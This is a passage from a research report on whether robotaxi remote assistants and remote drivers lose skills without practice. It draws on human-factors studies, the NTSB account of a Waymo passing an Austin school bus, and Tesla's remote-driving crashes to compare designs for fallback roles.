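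Remote assistants may not be able to tell whether they have got worse. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that experts who stop working altogether know they are out of practice, but experts who keep working with AI may not, because the results remain good. Their paper is theoretical and includes no measurements of this effect. The effect seems especially plausible at Waymo, where an agent may move on to another vehicle before the outcome of her last answer is clear.

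## Can someone judge driving well without practising control?

People can judge many traffic situations without controlling the vehicles in them. But in one laboratory experiment, people who had controlled a system were better at noticing its faults than people who had only watched it. Nobody appears to have tested this with remote assistants, so the evidence comes from industrial plants, simulated control tasks and uncrewed aircraft.

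A company whose remote staff give advice but never drive assumes that people can judge driving well without practising control. On this view, an assistant can learn to interpret a street scene and understand the vehicle, keep those skills through desk work, and lose nothing important by never steering.

### People who direct vehicles they don't operate

Air traffic controllers are the best evidence that someone can judge driving well without practising control. They tell pilots which heading and altitude to fly and keep many aircraft apart at once, but they don't have to be pilots themselves. Airline dispatchers plan routes and follow flights from an office. Both jobs depend heavily on projecting what will happen next, the third of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

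Remote assistants also start with practical experience that many controllers lack. The companies require nearly all of them to hold a driving licence, so most have probably felt a car brake on a wet road or misjudged a gap. If judging traffic takes some experience of control, they already have it, and many gain more by driving home from work.

However, a controller has a more capable partner than a remote assistant does. A pilot can look out of the window, ask what the controller meant, and refuse an instruction that makes no sense. An ADS is a much weaker check on bad advice. The controller also follows the same aircraft for some time, whereas a Waymo agent does not stay with one vehicle.

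A 2024 article on dispatchers in the air safety magazine HindSight notes that people talk about being "in the loop" when they directly control a machine. It describes dispatchers as out of the loop when a process is mostly opaque to them. If opacity is the main problem, a remote assistant might gain more from a screen showing the vehicle's next move, like Zoox's, than from driving practice.

### Bainbridge's objection

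The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against relying on people who no longer do the work themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plant operators, who watched an automatic system and had to take over when it failed.

She argues that an operator's sense of timing fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the plant like a beginner. He then has trouble with diagnosis too, because when the process behaves oddly, he can't easily tell whether something is wrong with the plant or he misjudged his last action.

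A remote driver could also have trouble telling her own errors from technical problems. If the car drifts towards the kerb, she needs to know whether she steered too late, the video delay has grown, or the steering is damaged. A remote assistant who never steers avoids this confusion because her own steering can't be the cause.

Bainbridge's second point, about knowledge, is harder for a judgement-only role to avoid. To deal with an unusual fault, an operator needs to understand the process well enough to invent a response. People recall such knowledge more easily if they use it often, and it "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". If they learn it in a classroom without practical exercises, they probably won't understand or remember much of it.

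Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills. Robotaxi companies could eventually face a similar problem. Today's assistants mostly learned to drive for their own reasons. If robotaxis become so common that fewer young people learn, companies will have to teach new assistants to drive.

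An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. Someone who must act quickly without this preparation has very little information. A remote assistant is in that position at every request. However, a blocked street is usually simpler than a chemical plant, and an assistant at Waymo can rewind the video.

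None of this proves that good judgement requires hands-on control. Bainbridge acknowledges that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at thinking about the process. By that reasoning, a busy remote assistant should keep her knowledge of common problems. The paper is also an argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own.

Interviews on two partly automated Norwegian ferries suggest that designers may underestimate what operators do. Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine designers and researchers, and five navigators, for *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. The navigators described themselves as a backup who took over when needed. The designers gave little weight to the practical skills and rules of thumb that navigators use on the spot, except in the most controlled takeovers. The study included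 few interviews and didn't measure performance, so it can't show how much those skills matter. But all the navigators held Norway's highest navigation licence, so the ferries relied on skills the crew had learned elsewhere, much as Bainbridge described.

### Watching and controlling in the laboratory

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested whether experience controlling a system makes people better at noticing its faults. Their earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment.

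Eighteen male students watched a target move around a small screen. In the control condition, they used a joystick to keep a cursor on the target. In the monitoring condition, a simulated autopilot moved the cursor and they only watched. At unpredictable moments the cursor began to respond differently to the controls, which made it harder to keep steady. The students had to pull a trigger as soon as they noticed the change. If they missed it, the system went back to normal after six seconds. Each two-and-a-half-minute trial contained about five of these failures.

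Each student took part on six days, and some changed conditions halfway through:

| Group | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled | Monitored |
| 2 | Monitored | Controlled |
| 3 | Monitored | Monitored |

Over the first three days, the students who controlled the cursor noticed failures faster and more accurately than those who monitored it. When group 1 switched to monitoring, it did better than students who were monitoring for the first time. By then, group 3 had spent three days monitoring, with no measurable benefit. Group 2 had an advantage on its first day of controlling but lost it by the second.

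Kessel and Wickens think that people who control a system build an internal model, a set of expectations about how it will respond, and can still use that model when they are only watching. While the students held the joystick, they could also feel their hand working harder after a failure. Group 1 no longer had that clue when it monitored, so its advantage must have come from something else.

This is the strongest experimental evidence against keeping judgement and control entirely apart. But there were apparently only six students in each group, and group 1 had controlled the same system a few days before. The fault was also a change in handling, which someone with a joystick is well placed to notice. A remote assistant more often has to recognise that the ADS has misread a cone or a hand signal, and steering might not help her much with that.

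The experiment applies better to someone who watches a robotaxi continuously, ready to press a stop button. If the car starts braking later than usual, a person who has driven that model may notice sooner. Driving a private car to work prepares them less well, because it teaches them how a different car responds.

In an earlier experiment by Kessel and Wickens, every student did both tasks, and the advantage of controlling was only about a fifth as large. Students monitored equally well in the two experiments, but the controllers did worse in the one that mixed the tasks. The researchers suspect that students who switched between tasks relied too much on what they saw and too little on what they felt. A job like Tesla's, which combines frequent advice with occasional driving, may therefore give operators less of the benefit of control than the amount of driving suggests. This is speculative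 because it rests on a comparison between two small experiments.

Controlling a system also takes attention. When Kessel and Wickens added a second task, the students became worse at noticing failures, especially if they were controlling the cursor. Bainbridge cites a 1981 study by Ephrath and Young in which people performed better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Even a remote driver with the best feel for how the car responds may miss a cyclist at a crowded junction.

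### Deciding without carrying out the decision

Remote assistants who choose a path do more than watch, so the monitoring students may be a poor comparison for them. Endsley and Kiris studied work closer to pure judgement in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. When the program failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

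Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they went from actively working with information to passively receiving it. An assistant who works out a route around a lorry is still actively deciding, even though she steers nothing, so she may stay more aware than an assistant who repeatedly approves routes the vehicle has chosen. This evidence suggests that taking decisions away from people could harm their awareness more than taking away the steering wheel.

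*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, divided a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people did the task with the computer handling different parts. While the automation worked, they performed best when the computer carried out the chosen action. When it failed, people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

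A remote assistant also chooses while the vehicle acts. If the ADS fails, though, she can leave the car stopped and send for roadside staff, so she may never have to take over the part she hasn't practised. The result matters much more for an operator who normally advises but then has to drive. Both experiments measured how people coped with a failure soon after working with the automation, so they don't show whether skills fade over months.

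### Uncrewed aircraft

Uncrewed aircraft are a natural comparison because people fly some with a stick and direct others through headings, waypoints or menus. *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, by Kevin Williams of the US Federal Aviation Administration, also mentions knobs, buttons and several kinds of mouse control.

The typical errors depend on the controls. Pilots who stand within sight of the aircraft and fly it with a hand-held joystick can turn it the wrong way when it comes towards them, because its left is then their right. With more automated controls, an operator can be mistaken about which mode the system is in, so a sensible command does something unexpected. Because of this mode confusion, Williams recommends controls that always work in the same way.

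Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, links accidents to both kinds of problem and to a third, the transfer of control between stations during a flight. In 2006 a Predator B crashed in Arizona after such a transfer. Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, attribute the crash directly to a display failure followed by a failed handover between operators, and also identify many underlying errors that the official investigation had not addressed. A Tesla operator who takes control of a stranded robotaxi also has to manage a handover, but at 2 mph or less she is much more likely to stop safely if it goes wrong.

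It is hard to tell from accident records whether aircraft flown by stick crash more often than those directed by menu. The Army's version of the Predator took off and landed automatically, unlike the Air Force's, according to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009). But Aviation Today (2005) reported that the Air Force used trained pilots for its large aircraft, while the other services mostly gave smaller, cheaper ones to enlisted staff who weren't pilots. A difference in crash rates could therefore come from the controls, the people, the aircraft or the missions.

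Prior experience may also affect which problems people notice. A 2005 review by Tvaryanas and colleagues found that 26.5% of Predator accidents involved problems with instruments and sensory feedback, while such problems were less apparent with other uncrewed aircraft. The reviewers speculated that Air Force pilots, who were used to sitting in an aircraft, were more likely to notice what the ground station lacked.

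### Do pilots make better operators?

*An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012) avoided the differences between aircraft by using one simulator. Sixteen licensed pilots and 16 people with no flying experience each directed a simulated uncrewed Cessna along a 60-mile route. Half clicked buttons to change its heading and altitude, and the others monitored it while it followed waypoints. Because nobody used a control stick, the experiment tested whether people who had learned to control an aircraft were better at directing one, which is close to the question about remote assistants.

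The aircraft started about three degrees off course and would have missed the next waypoint by 0.8 miles. Every pilot giving heading commands corrected the error, but several non-pilots did nothing, even though a box on the screen showed how far the aircraft was from the route. On the second leg, the pilots followed the route more closely than the automatic mode did.

The pilots were also quicker to deal with a heading fault. Participants knew the display would warn them once the aircraft had drifted ten degrees from its commanded heading. Three of the eight pilots who had no sound acted before the warning, while none of the non-pilots did. Pilots who expected an audible alarm also waited for it.

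Williams doubted that only the pilots had noticed the aircraft going off course. Some people in both groups clearly noticed the heading fault early, because they moved the cursor to the recovery button and waited. The pilots may have differed mainly in thinking that a small error was worth correcting. A company could perhaps teach remote assistants this standard without teaching them to drive remotely.

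Pilots were no better at judging where the aircraft was relative to its starting point, although Williams had expected them to be. They were also no better at spotting nearby traffic. One pilot missed another aircraft because he had zoomed in on the map to follow the route more precisely. These results support the view that people can learn some spatial judgement without flying.

The differences may not be due to flying experience. People who choose to become pilots may already be more careful, and Williams mentions personality as a possible explanation. The groups also differed in sex, with 12 of the 16 pilots being men, compared with seven of the non-pilots. The flight took only about 40 minutes, so it shows how beginners performed at an unfamiliar desk, not what they would have learned with practice.

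In 2008 the US Air Force was short of drone pilots and began a trial to see whether people without pilot training could learn the job. *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists what they would have to master, including talking to air traffic control, filing flight plans, flying by instruments and knowing the rules of war. Most of this is knowledge that a person could learn without first flying a fighter. Much of what a pilot brings to the job may be knowledge of this kind, just as much of what a licensed driver brings to remote assistance may be knowledge of the road rules.

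### Finding out whether the answer was right

People learn much less from practice if they never find out how they did. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to learn from and they get timely feedback on their judgements. A driver who brakes too late feels it immediately, but a remote assistant who misreads a worker's signal may not see the result, because they may be looking at another street by the time the vehicle acts.

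Bainbridge noted the same difference in other automated work. People who control something by hand often see the results within seconds and correct their mistakes. When they set up or monitor automatic equipment, they may make the same kind of mistake but get too little feedback to notice it.

Robotaxi companies have disclosed very little about what their assistants learn about the outcomes of their answers. No company appears to have said how often or how soon it tells them. In the Waymo case with the cyclist, the agent evidently stayed long enough to see the vehicle reject one path and to suggest what to do next. Tesla coaches operators when an audit finds a gap in their knowledge.

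Watching the vehicle for longer would help an assistant learn, but the outcome can mislead her. Suppose she misreads a worker's signal and tells a robotaxi to go when it should have waited. If no car is coming, the vehicle gets through safely and she concludes that her answer was right. She needs someone to review the decision itself, especially when nothing went wrong. Rejection by the ADS is also ambiguous, because she might have overlooked a hazard or the software might still be misinterpreting the scene.

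One small study suggests that practice without guidance may not help uncrewed-aircraft crews. Cuevas, Kendrick and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating UAS Operator Characteristics Influencing Mission Success*, had student crews of two search a simulated harbour for a ship and deal with an emergency. Students with more hours of voluntary simulator practice tended to be in crews that managed their tasks less well, with a correlation of −0.51. Cuevas and colleagues suggest that the practice did not help because no instructor was there to correct the students. It is just as possible that the weaker students practised more because they needed to.

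Students who had flown crewed aircraft tended to be in crews that worked together better (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots receive training in teamwork, so this is weak evidence for the value of hand control. The researchers compared many kinds of experience with several measures of performance across only eight crews, so some of the correlations could easily be due to chance.

Feedback alone may not be enough either. In the Kessel and Wickens experiment, the students who only monitored received feedback after every trial, just as the controllers did. They improved within each three-day half of the experiment, so they were able to learn, but unlike the controllers, they got no measurable advantage in the second half from their practice in the first.

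### What counts as experience?

Prior control experience, current practice and knowledge of how the ADS fails are different things, but arguments about whether remote assistants should drive often treat driving experience as one thing. Anna has prior control experience because she steered remotely until two years ago, while Carla has current practice because she steers every day. An assistant who has investigated hundreds of stuck vehicles may have neither, but she knows how the ADS fails.

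Some evidence suggests that prior control experience helps people notice faults and correct small errors, but it comes from people whose practice was also recent. The students had been controlling the cursor that week, and the pilots in the Cessna simulator had flown an average of 22.5 hours in the previous 90 days. We can't tell from either experiment whether Anna would still have an advantage after two years, or whether Carla's daily practice would add anything to it.

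Control experience doesn't guarantee good diagnosis. The 747 pilots had thousands of hours of flying and still struggled to follow up on faulty instruments. For an assistant, knowledge of the ADS may be more useful than either kind of control experience, because with it she knows to suspect a dirty camera when a free lane looks blocked. No experiment appears to have measured the value of this knowledge separately from control experience. Researchers could measure it by giving the same recorded cases, some with hidden faults, to former remote drivers, current remote drivers, and assistants trained only in how the ADS fails.

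A remote assistant can't learn the driving software's faults by driving her own car. What she knows about them also goes out of date faster than what she knows about traffic, such as how cyclists behave, because a software update can remove a fault she had learned to look for and introduce one she has never seen.

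## What do incidents on the road show about remote operators' skills?

In January 2026 a Waymo remote assistant gave a wrong answer that sent a robotaxi past a stopped school bus. Tesla's remote drivers have steered cars into a fence, a construction barricade and a tree stump. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether any of these operators had lost a skill, because the public accounts leave out what they had practised and what they saw.

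### A wrong answer in Austin

The school-bus case appears to be the best-documented example of wrong advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, is still looking into it. The details below come from its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

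At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo was coming the other way. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with nothing dividing the traffic. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

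The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed on the Waymo's side of the road, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

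It isn't clear whether the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported for Reuters that they did. The NTSB mentions three of the cars before it mentions the question, but doesn't say that they prompted it.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, so the headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the agency's findings. The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). It does not appear to have published anything more about the agent's answer. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving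 car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The investigation opened in January 2026, so by his estimate the report would appear in early 2027 at the soonest.

### Why did the agent say no?

At least six explanations fit the public account. The table lists the evidence that would support each one.

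| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent had lost the skill | Correct answers to similar questions in the past, then a long gap, then errors |
| The agent had never learned it | Errors on similar questions from the start, or no such cases in training |
| The agent had a lapse | Correct answers to similar questions shortly before and after, perhaps with an unusually hasty reply this time |
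| The view was poor or out of date | Recorded screen images in which the lights and stop arms are hidden, blurred or late |
| The question was confusing | Other agents make the same mistake with this question, but not with a clearer one |
| The passing cars misled the agent | Other agents answer wrongly when they see the cars pass, but correctly when someone edits the cars out |

The agent could plausibly have lost skill only if the agent rarely got such questions. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its vehicles meet thousands of school buses a week. Waymo doesn't publish how often the vehicles ask an agent for help with them, so the shares used here are invented. If the vehicles meet 3,000 buses a week and ask for help with one in ten, the 294 agents estimated earlier get about one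 question each per week on average, which leaves little time to forget. If they ask for help with one in a hundred, the average gap between an agent's questions is nearly ten weeks.

The agent almost certainly knew that drivers have to stop for school buses, but may not have known how the rule applies here. Someone who believed that oncoming traffic could continue on such a wide road might have said "No" to mean that the Waymo was free to go. More practice at reading video would not fix such a gap in knowledge.

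The three cars in the lane beside the bus drove between it and the Waymo, so they may have briefly blocked the cameras' view of the bus. Flashing lights can also look dark at a quick glance. But the stop arms stayed out, and Waymo's agents can rewind the video. The usual delay to Waymo's American centres is too short to explain the error, unless the picture had frozen.

The wording combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" could answer either. The NTSB doesn't say whether the agent could choose "not sure". The question mentions the dangerous possibility, which should make an agent look for it, so it isn't leading in the usual sense. But if most questions of this kind concern buses with their signals off, agents may get used to saying "No".

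Four cars had passed the bus before the agent replied. Other drivers' behavior is normally a good clue to what the rules allow, but here it was misleading. Five human drivers at the scene passed the bus in total, so regular driving evidently doesn't guarantee the right decision, although some of them may have seen the signals and ignored them.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, an agent with little recent practice might rely more on what other cars are doing, or be more easily confused by the question.

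A regulator could obtain much of the missing evidence. In December 2025, before this incident, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent Waymo 12 requests about its vehicles' behaviour around school buses. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked when vehicles had requested help, what criteria decide whether a vehicle may pass a stopped bus, and how Waymo changes the agents' interface. It also asked for all video of remote assistance in each incident, which would help investigators identify a poor view or a hasty reply. But NHTSA did not specifically ask for agents' training records or earlier answers, which investigators would need to tell whether an agent had lost a skill or never had it.

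NHTSA later asked Waymo about another of its crashes, and this time it also asked where the remote staff were and what the latency was. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's vehicles had been passing stopped school buses for months before the agent's mistake, and the company attributed this to software. It explained the fault in the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The ADS is designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. An update released in August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, a Waymo that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on because the ADS calculated that the car was in the bus's way.

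Waymo installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and in December filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The recall report doesn't mention remote assistance.

The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

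Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, so the lack of citations is less reassuring than it sounds.

NHTSA's query examines a software remedy, so it isn't evidence about remote assistants. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed. The Austin case also differs from the fault in the recall, because the Waymo stopped, asked a remote assistant, and acted on the answer rather than deciding by itself that it was in the way. NHTSA intends to find out what caused the later incidents and may discover other wrong answers among them, but it has not reported any yet.

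### Would the vehicle reject a bad answer?

The companies say the ADS rejects unsafe advice, which is credible when its sensors can detect the danger. In one case, a Waymo vehicle rejected a suggested path because of a cyclist.

The Austin vehicle couldn't check the answer in this way. It had sent a query about the signals, presumably because its own reading of them was uncertain, so it had no reliable answer to compare with the one it received. A test for obstacles would also have allowed the manoeuvre, because the path past the bus was clear, and the vehicle did get past without hitting anything.

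The ADS could still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

0.9 × 0.01 ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

That is too high to drive past children, so the vehicle should not move. But if it had started out completely unsure, at 50%, a "No" would reduce the chance to 1%, and it might reasonably go. The check therefore works worst when the vehicle is unsure, which is when it most needs help.

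This method also depends on knowing how accurate the agents are. If their accuracy slipped from 99% to 95% without anyone noticing, the 1% risk would really be 5%. These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't said whether its software weighs answers like this, but the example shows how a vehicle that checks every answer could still miss a modest loss of judgement in its agents.

Vehicles must stop for school buses to protect a child who appears too late for anyone to avoid. Waymo defends its school-bus record by saying that its vehicles can still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability lowers the risk but does not remove it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that on 23 January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California.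 Waymo says the car detected her immediately and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Her injuries were minor. Nothing suggests that bad advice from a remote assistant played a part, and an assistant phoned the emergency services afterwards. But fast detection did not prevent the collision, so it is a poor substitute for staying stopped for a school bus.

In other requests, too, the vehicle needs a kind of permission from the assistant. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Darcyne Foldenauer of the industry consortium AVSC describes a vehicle that meets temporary lane lines leading onto the hard shoulder. Driving there normally breaks the rules, so the vehicle requests confirmation first. If the lines are old and the road crew forgot to remove them, confirming may be wrong even if the shoulder is empty.

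Waymo says in a filing with California's utilities regulator that a vehicle at a junction with dead traffic lights may prompt an agent to verify that it is "safe and appropriate to proceed". The vehicle then waits for the reply. A careless answer can put people in danger, even if the software would brake for an approaching car it detects.

### The vehicle that doesn't ask

Koopman told AutoVision News that frequent requests for help may cost a company money but aren't a safety problem in themselves. He worries more about a vehicle that should have called for help and instead is "driving confused without realizing it".

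The recall fits his description. According to Waymo, the software reached a wrong conclusion about being in the way and acted on it. That fault is linked to 12 citations, while the NTSB has described one wrong answer from an agent. The comparison is rough because nobody has published how many of the other violations involved an agent. Assistants at companies like Waymo don't watch the road continuously, so even the most skilled can't help if the vehicle doesn't request it.

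Having vehicles send more requests also has drawbacks. During a blackout in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles sent far more confirmation requests than usual from about five in the afternoon, and assistants took longer to reply. The vehicles waited at dark junctions for the replies. A company that sets its vehicles to send requests more readily gives its assistants more practice, but also more routine questions to hurry through and more chances to get one wrong.

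### Collisions under remote driving

Tesla has reported three crashes that involved an operator controlling the car remotely. All were slow, and none caused an injury.

The first two incidents are the Austin collisions with a fence and a barricade. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, reproduces condensed versions of the reports on both, along with 15 other Tesla reports. In the fence crash, the car had stopped at the right side of the street, and the remote driver then turned left across the street and hit the fence at 8 mph. In the barricade crash, the remote driver was driving straight ahead.

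The third happened in Houston in May 2026, as reported in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). A car that needed help getting out of a dead-end road went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla calls the person a "remote assistance operator" but lists the driver as remote. It says the ADS "was being supported remotely" when the car went onto the grass, so it is hard to tell whether the operator was driving or advising at that point.

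Even crashes under remote driving don't clearly come from poor steering. The fence crash looks most like a failure of motor skill, since the driver may have oversteered because of the video delay. But the driver may instead have misjudged the width of the street or not seen the kerb. Hitting a barricade while going straight ahead suggests a problem with seeing the object or judging the gap. In Houston, perhaps nobody could have seen the stump, and the worse decision may have been to use the slope at all.

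The safety monitors in the two Austin cars didn't prevent the collisions. Tesla's 10 mph limit probably kept the damage small, but it didn't give the remote drivers enough time to avoid a stationary object.

Companies don't file crash reports for remote interventions that go well, so every intervention in those reports ended in a collision, a pattern Electrek finds notable. These three crashes are among 22 that Tesla had reported, or about one in seven. Remote drivers probably cover far less than a seventh of the fleet's miles, since Tesla uses them only as a last resort. This suggests that remote driving is riskier per mile than the fleet's ordinary driving. But remote drivers take over in awkward places where the software is already stuck, so the comparison can't show that they drive badly.

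The crashes were also hard to find. Tesla kept its crash descriptions confidential until May 2026. A form field for the type of driver should identify remote driving, but Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) shows that the January report lists "None" there. Of the three reports, only the Houston report lists a remote driver in that field.

### What incident reports can't measure

Three collisions and one bad answer do not show that remote driving is more dangerous than remote assistance. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes to the government, but they need not report a wrong answer that leads to no crash. The Austin case became public because the school bus had cameras that film passing traffic. Koopman notes that this is why most of the school-bus reports come from Austin. If an assistant wrongly sends a vehicle through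 a red light at an empty junction, probably nobody outside the company will find out.

Companies don't disclose how often their remote operators step in, so one known error could be one in a hundred similar answers or one in a million. Even a reliable error rate wouldn't show whether skills had faded unless the company also recorded how long each operator had gone without practice.

Measuring this takes a lot of data. If agents gave wrong answers 1% of the time after recent practice and 2% of the time after a long gap, a researcher would need about 4,600 answers, half from each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At the hypothetical request rate used earlier, Waymo's agents would get 40,000 requests a week, so the company could study its common cases within days.

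Skill at handling rare cases is much harder to measure from incidents, and it is the skill most likely to suffer from lack of practice. If a type of case arises once every 100,000 miles, Waymo's fleet of February 2026 would take more than two years to encounter 4,600 of them, or about 22 years if it arises once every million miles. A company that waits for incidents on the road would therefore learn very little about whether its assistants are losing these skills, even if its records were complete.

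## How should a fallback role be designed, given what fades?

A large fleet should probably have most remote staff only give advice, assign any remote driving to a small team that does it often enough to stay in practice, and have a field crew handle the rest. A small fleet has too few cases to keep such a team in practice, so it should probably rely on the field crew. This judgement rests on task analysis and research into skill retention, because nobody appears to have compared whole designs in service.

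### Five designs

Real companies mix these designs, but the simple versions show where each is weak.

| Design | What staff rarely practise | What can happen if they do it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | Making a plan, finding faults, steering | The vehicle acts on a wrong permission |
| Waypoints or path approval | Finding faults, steering, and drawing paths if the vehicle usually proposes one | The vehicle rejects the path, gets stuck again, or takes a clear path that it should not take |
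| Assistance plus rare low-speed remote driving | Steering with a delay | The car hits something slowly |
| Assistants plus a separate team of remote drivers | For assistants, the hardest cases | An assistant fails to pass on a hard case |
| Assistance with a field crew and no remote driving | Remote steering, which nobody needs | Nothing, but the vehicle waits for the crew |

A wrong yes/no answer can be hard for the vehicle to catch, even though yes/no answers look like the safest design because the person does so little. In the Austin school-bus case, the agent's wrong "No" was hard to catch because the path ahead was clear. A different form of question could help. If the agent had chosen between "lights flashing", "lights off" and "can't tell", the answer would have described the bus, and the agent could have expressed doubt.

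Setting waypoints keeps some of the operator's planning skill in use. The vehicle can reject a path that runs through a parked car, but it may not reject an unobstructed path that breaks a rule.

A field crew relies on ordinary driving, which most adults with a licence have overlearned. The crew also sees the street directly and can wipe a dirty camera. But it takes time to arrive, and it is in danger on a fast road. Some robotaxis also have no steering wheel, so the crew can't drive them in the ordinary way. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules distinguishes stranded vehicles with manual controls, which a person at the scene can drive, from those without, which a remote driver supports. A company that has the second kind of vehicle and no remote drivers may have to send a tow truck.

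### Why rare remote driving is the weak point

The third design depends on what a German working group calls event-based remote driving. As Shi and colleagues describe it, when the ADS meets a situation it cannot solve, it requests a remote driver, who drives for a limited time or distance and then hands the task back. This driver practises only when the ADS makes such a request, unlike a continuous remote driver, who drives whole trips and so practises on every shift.

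This makes the third design the most vulnerable to loss of motor skill. A remote assistant who never drives can't cause a crash by steering badly, and a specialist has recent practice. The person in the third design has to steer but may not have done so for months. She has to take over without warning, in a place that was too difficult for the software. Most people regain a rusty skill quickly, but she has to regain it during the manoeuvre.

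There is still a good case for letting the remote operator drive. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped in the motorway lane next to the hard shoulder and must roll 20 metres to get clear of the traffic. At 2 mph this takes about 22 seconds. If one vehicle comes down that lane every three seconds, about 20 approach during the minute the operator spends connecting and looking around, and seven more while the car moves. About 400 approach if the car instead waits 20 minutes for a field crew. These numbers are invented, but the difference is large enough that a slow, clumsy move could easily be safer than waiting.

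German rules for autonomous vehicles account for the same problem. If a stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it is removed before the technical supervisor carries out the usual investigation, which then relies on the recorded data.

However, the motorway argument supports moving the car more than it supports steering it by hand. The shoulder is straight and right beside the lane, so fixed steering angles like those in Waymo's unused tool may be enough. Steering by hand is more useful in a tight car park or on a dead-end road, where waiting for a crew usually does less harm.

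This doesn't hold for a car stuck at an angle across a railway crossing or one blocking an ambulance on a narrow street, where both speed and steering are needed. A company should estimate how often its vehicles get stuck in such places before deciding that every assistant needs a joystick. California may eventually provide better figures, since the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that manufacturers must report vehicle immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue by itself.

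### Speed caps and collision checks

A low speed limit shortens a remote driver's stopping distance. Suppose she takes one second to react, the total delay is 0.3 seconds, and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs nearly 8 metres to stop from 10 mph, but about 1.2 metres from 2 mph.

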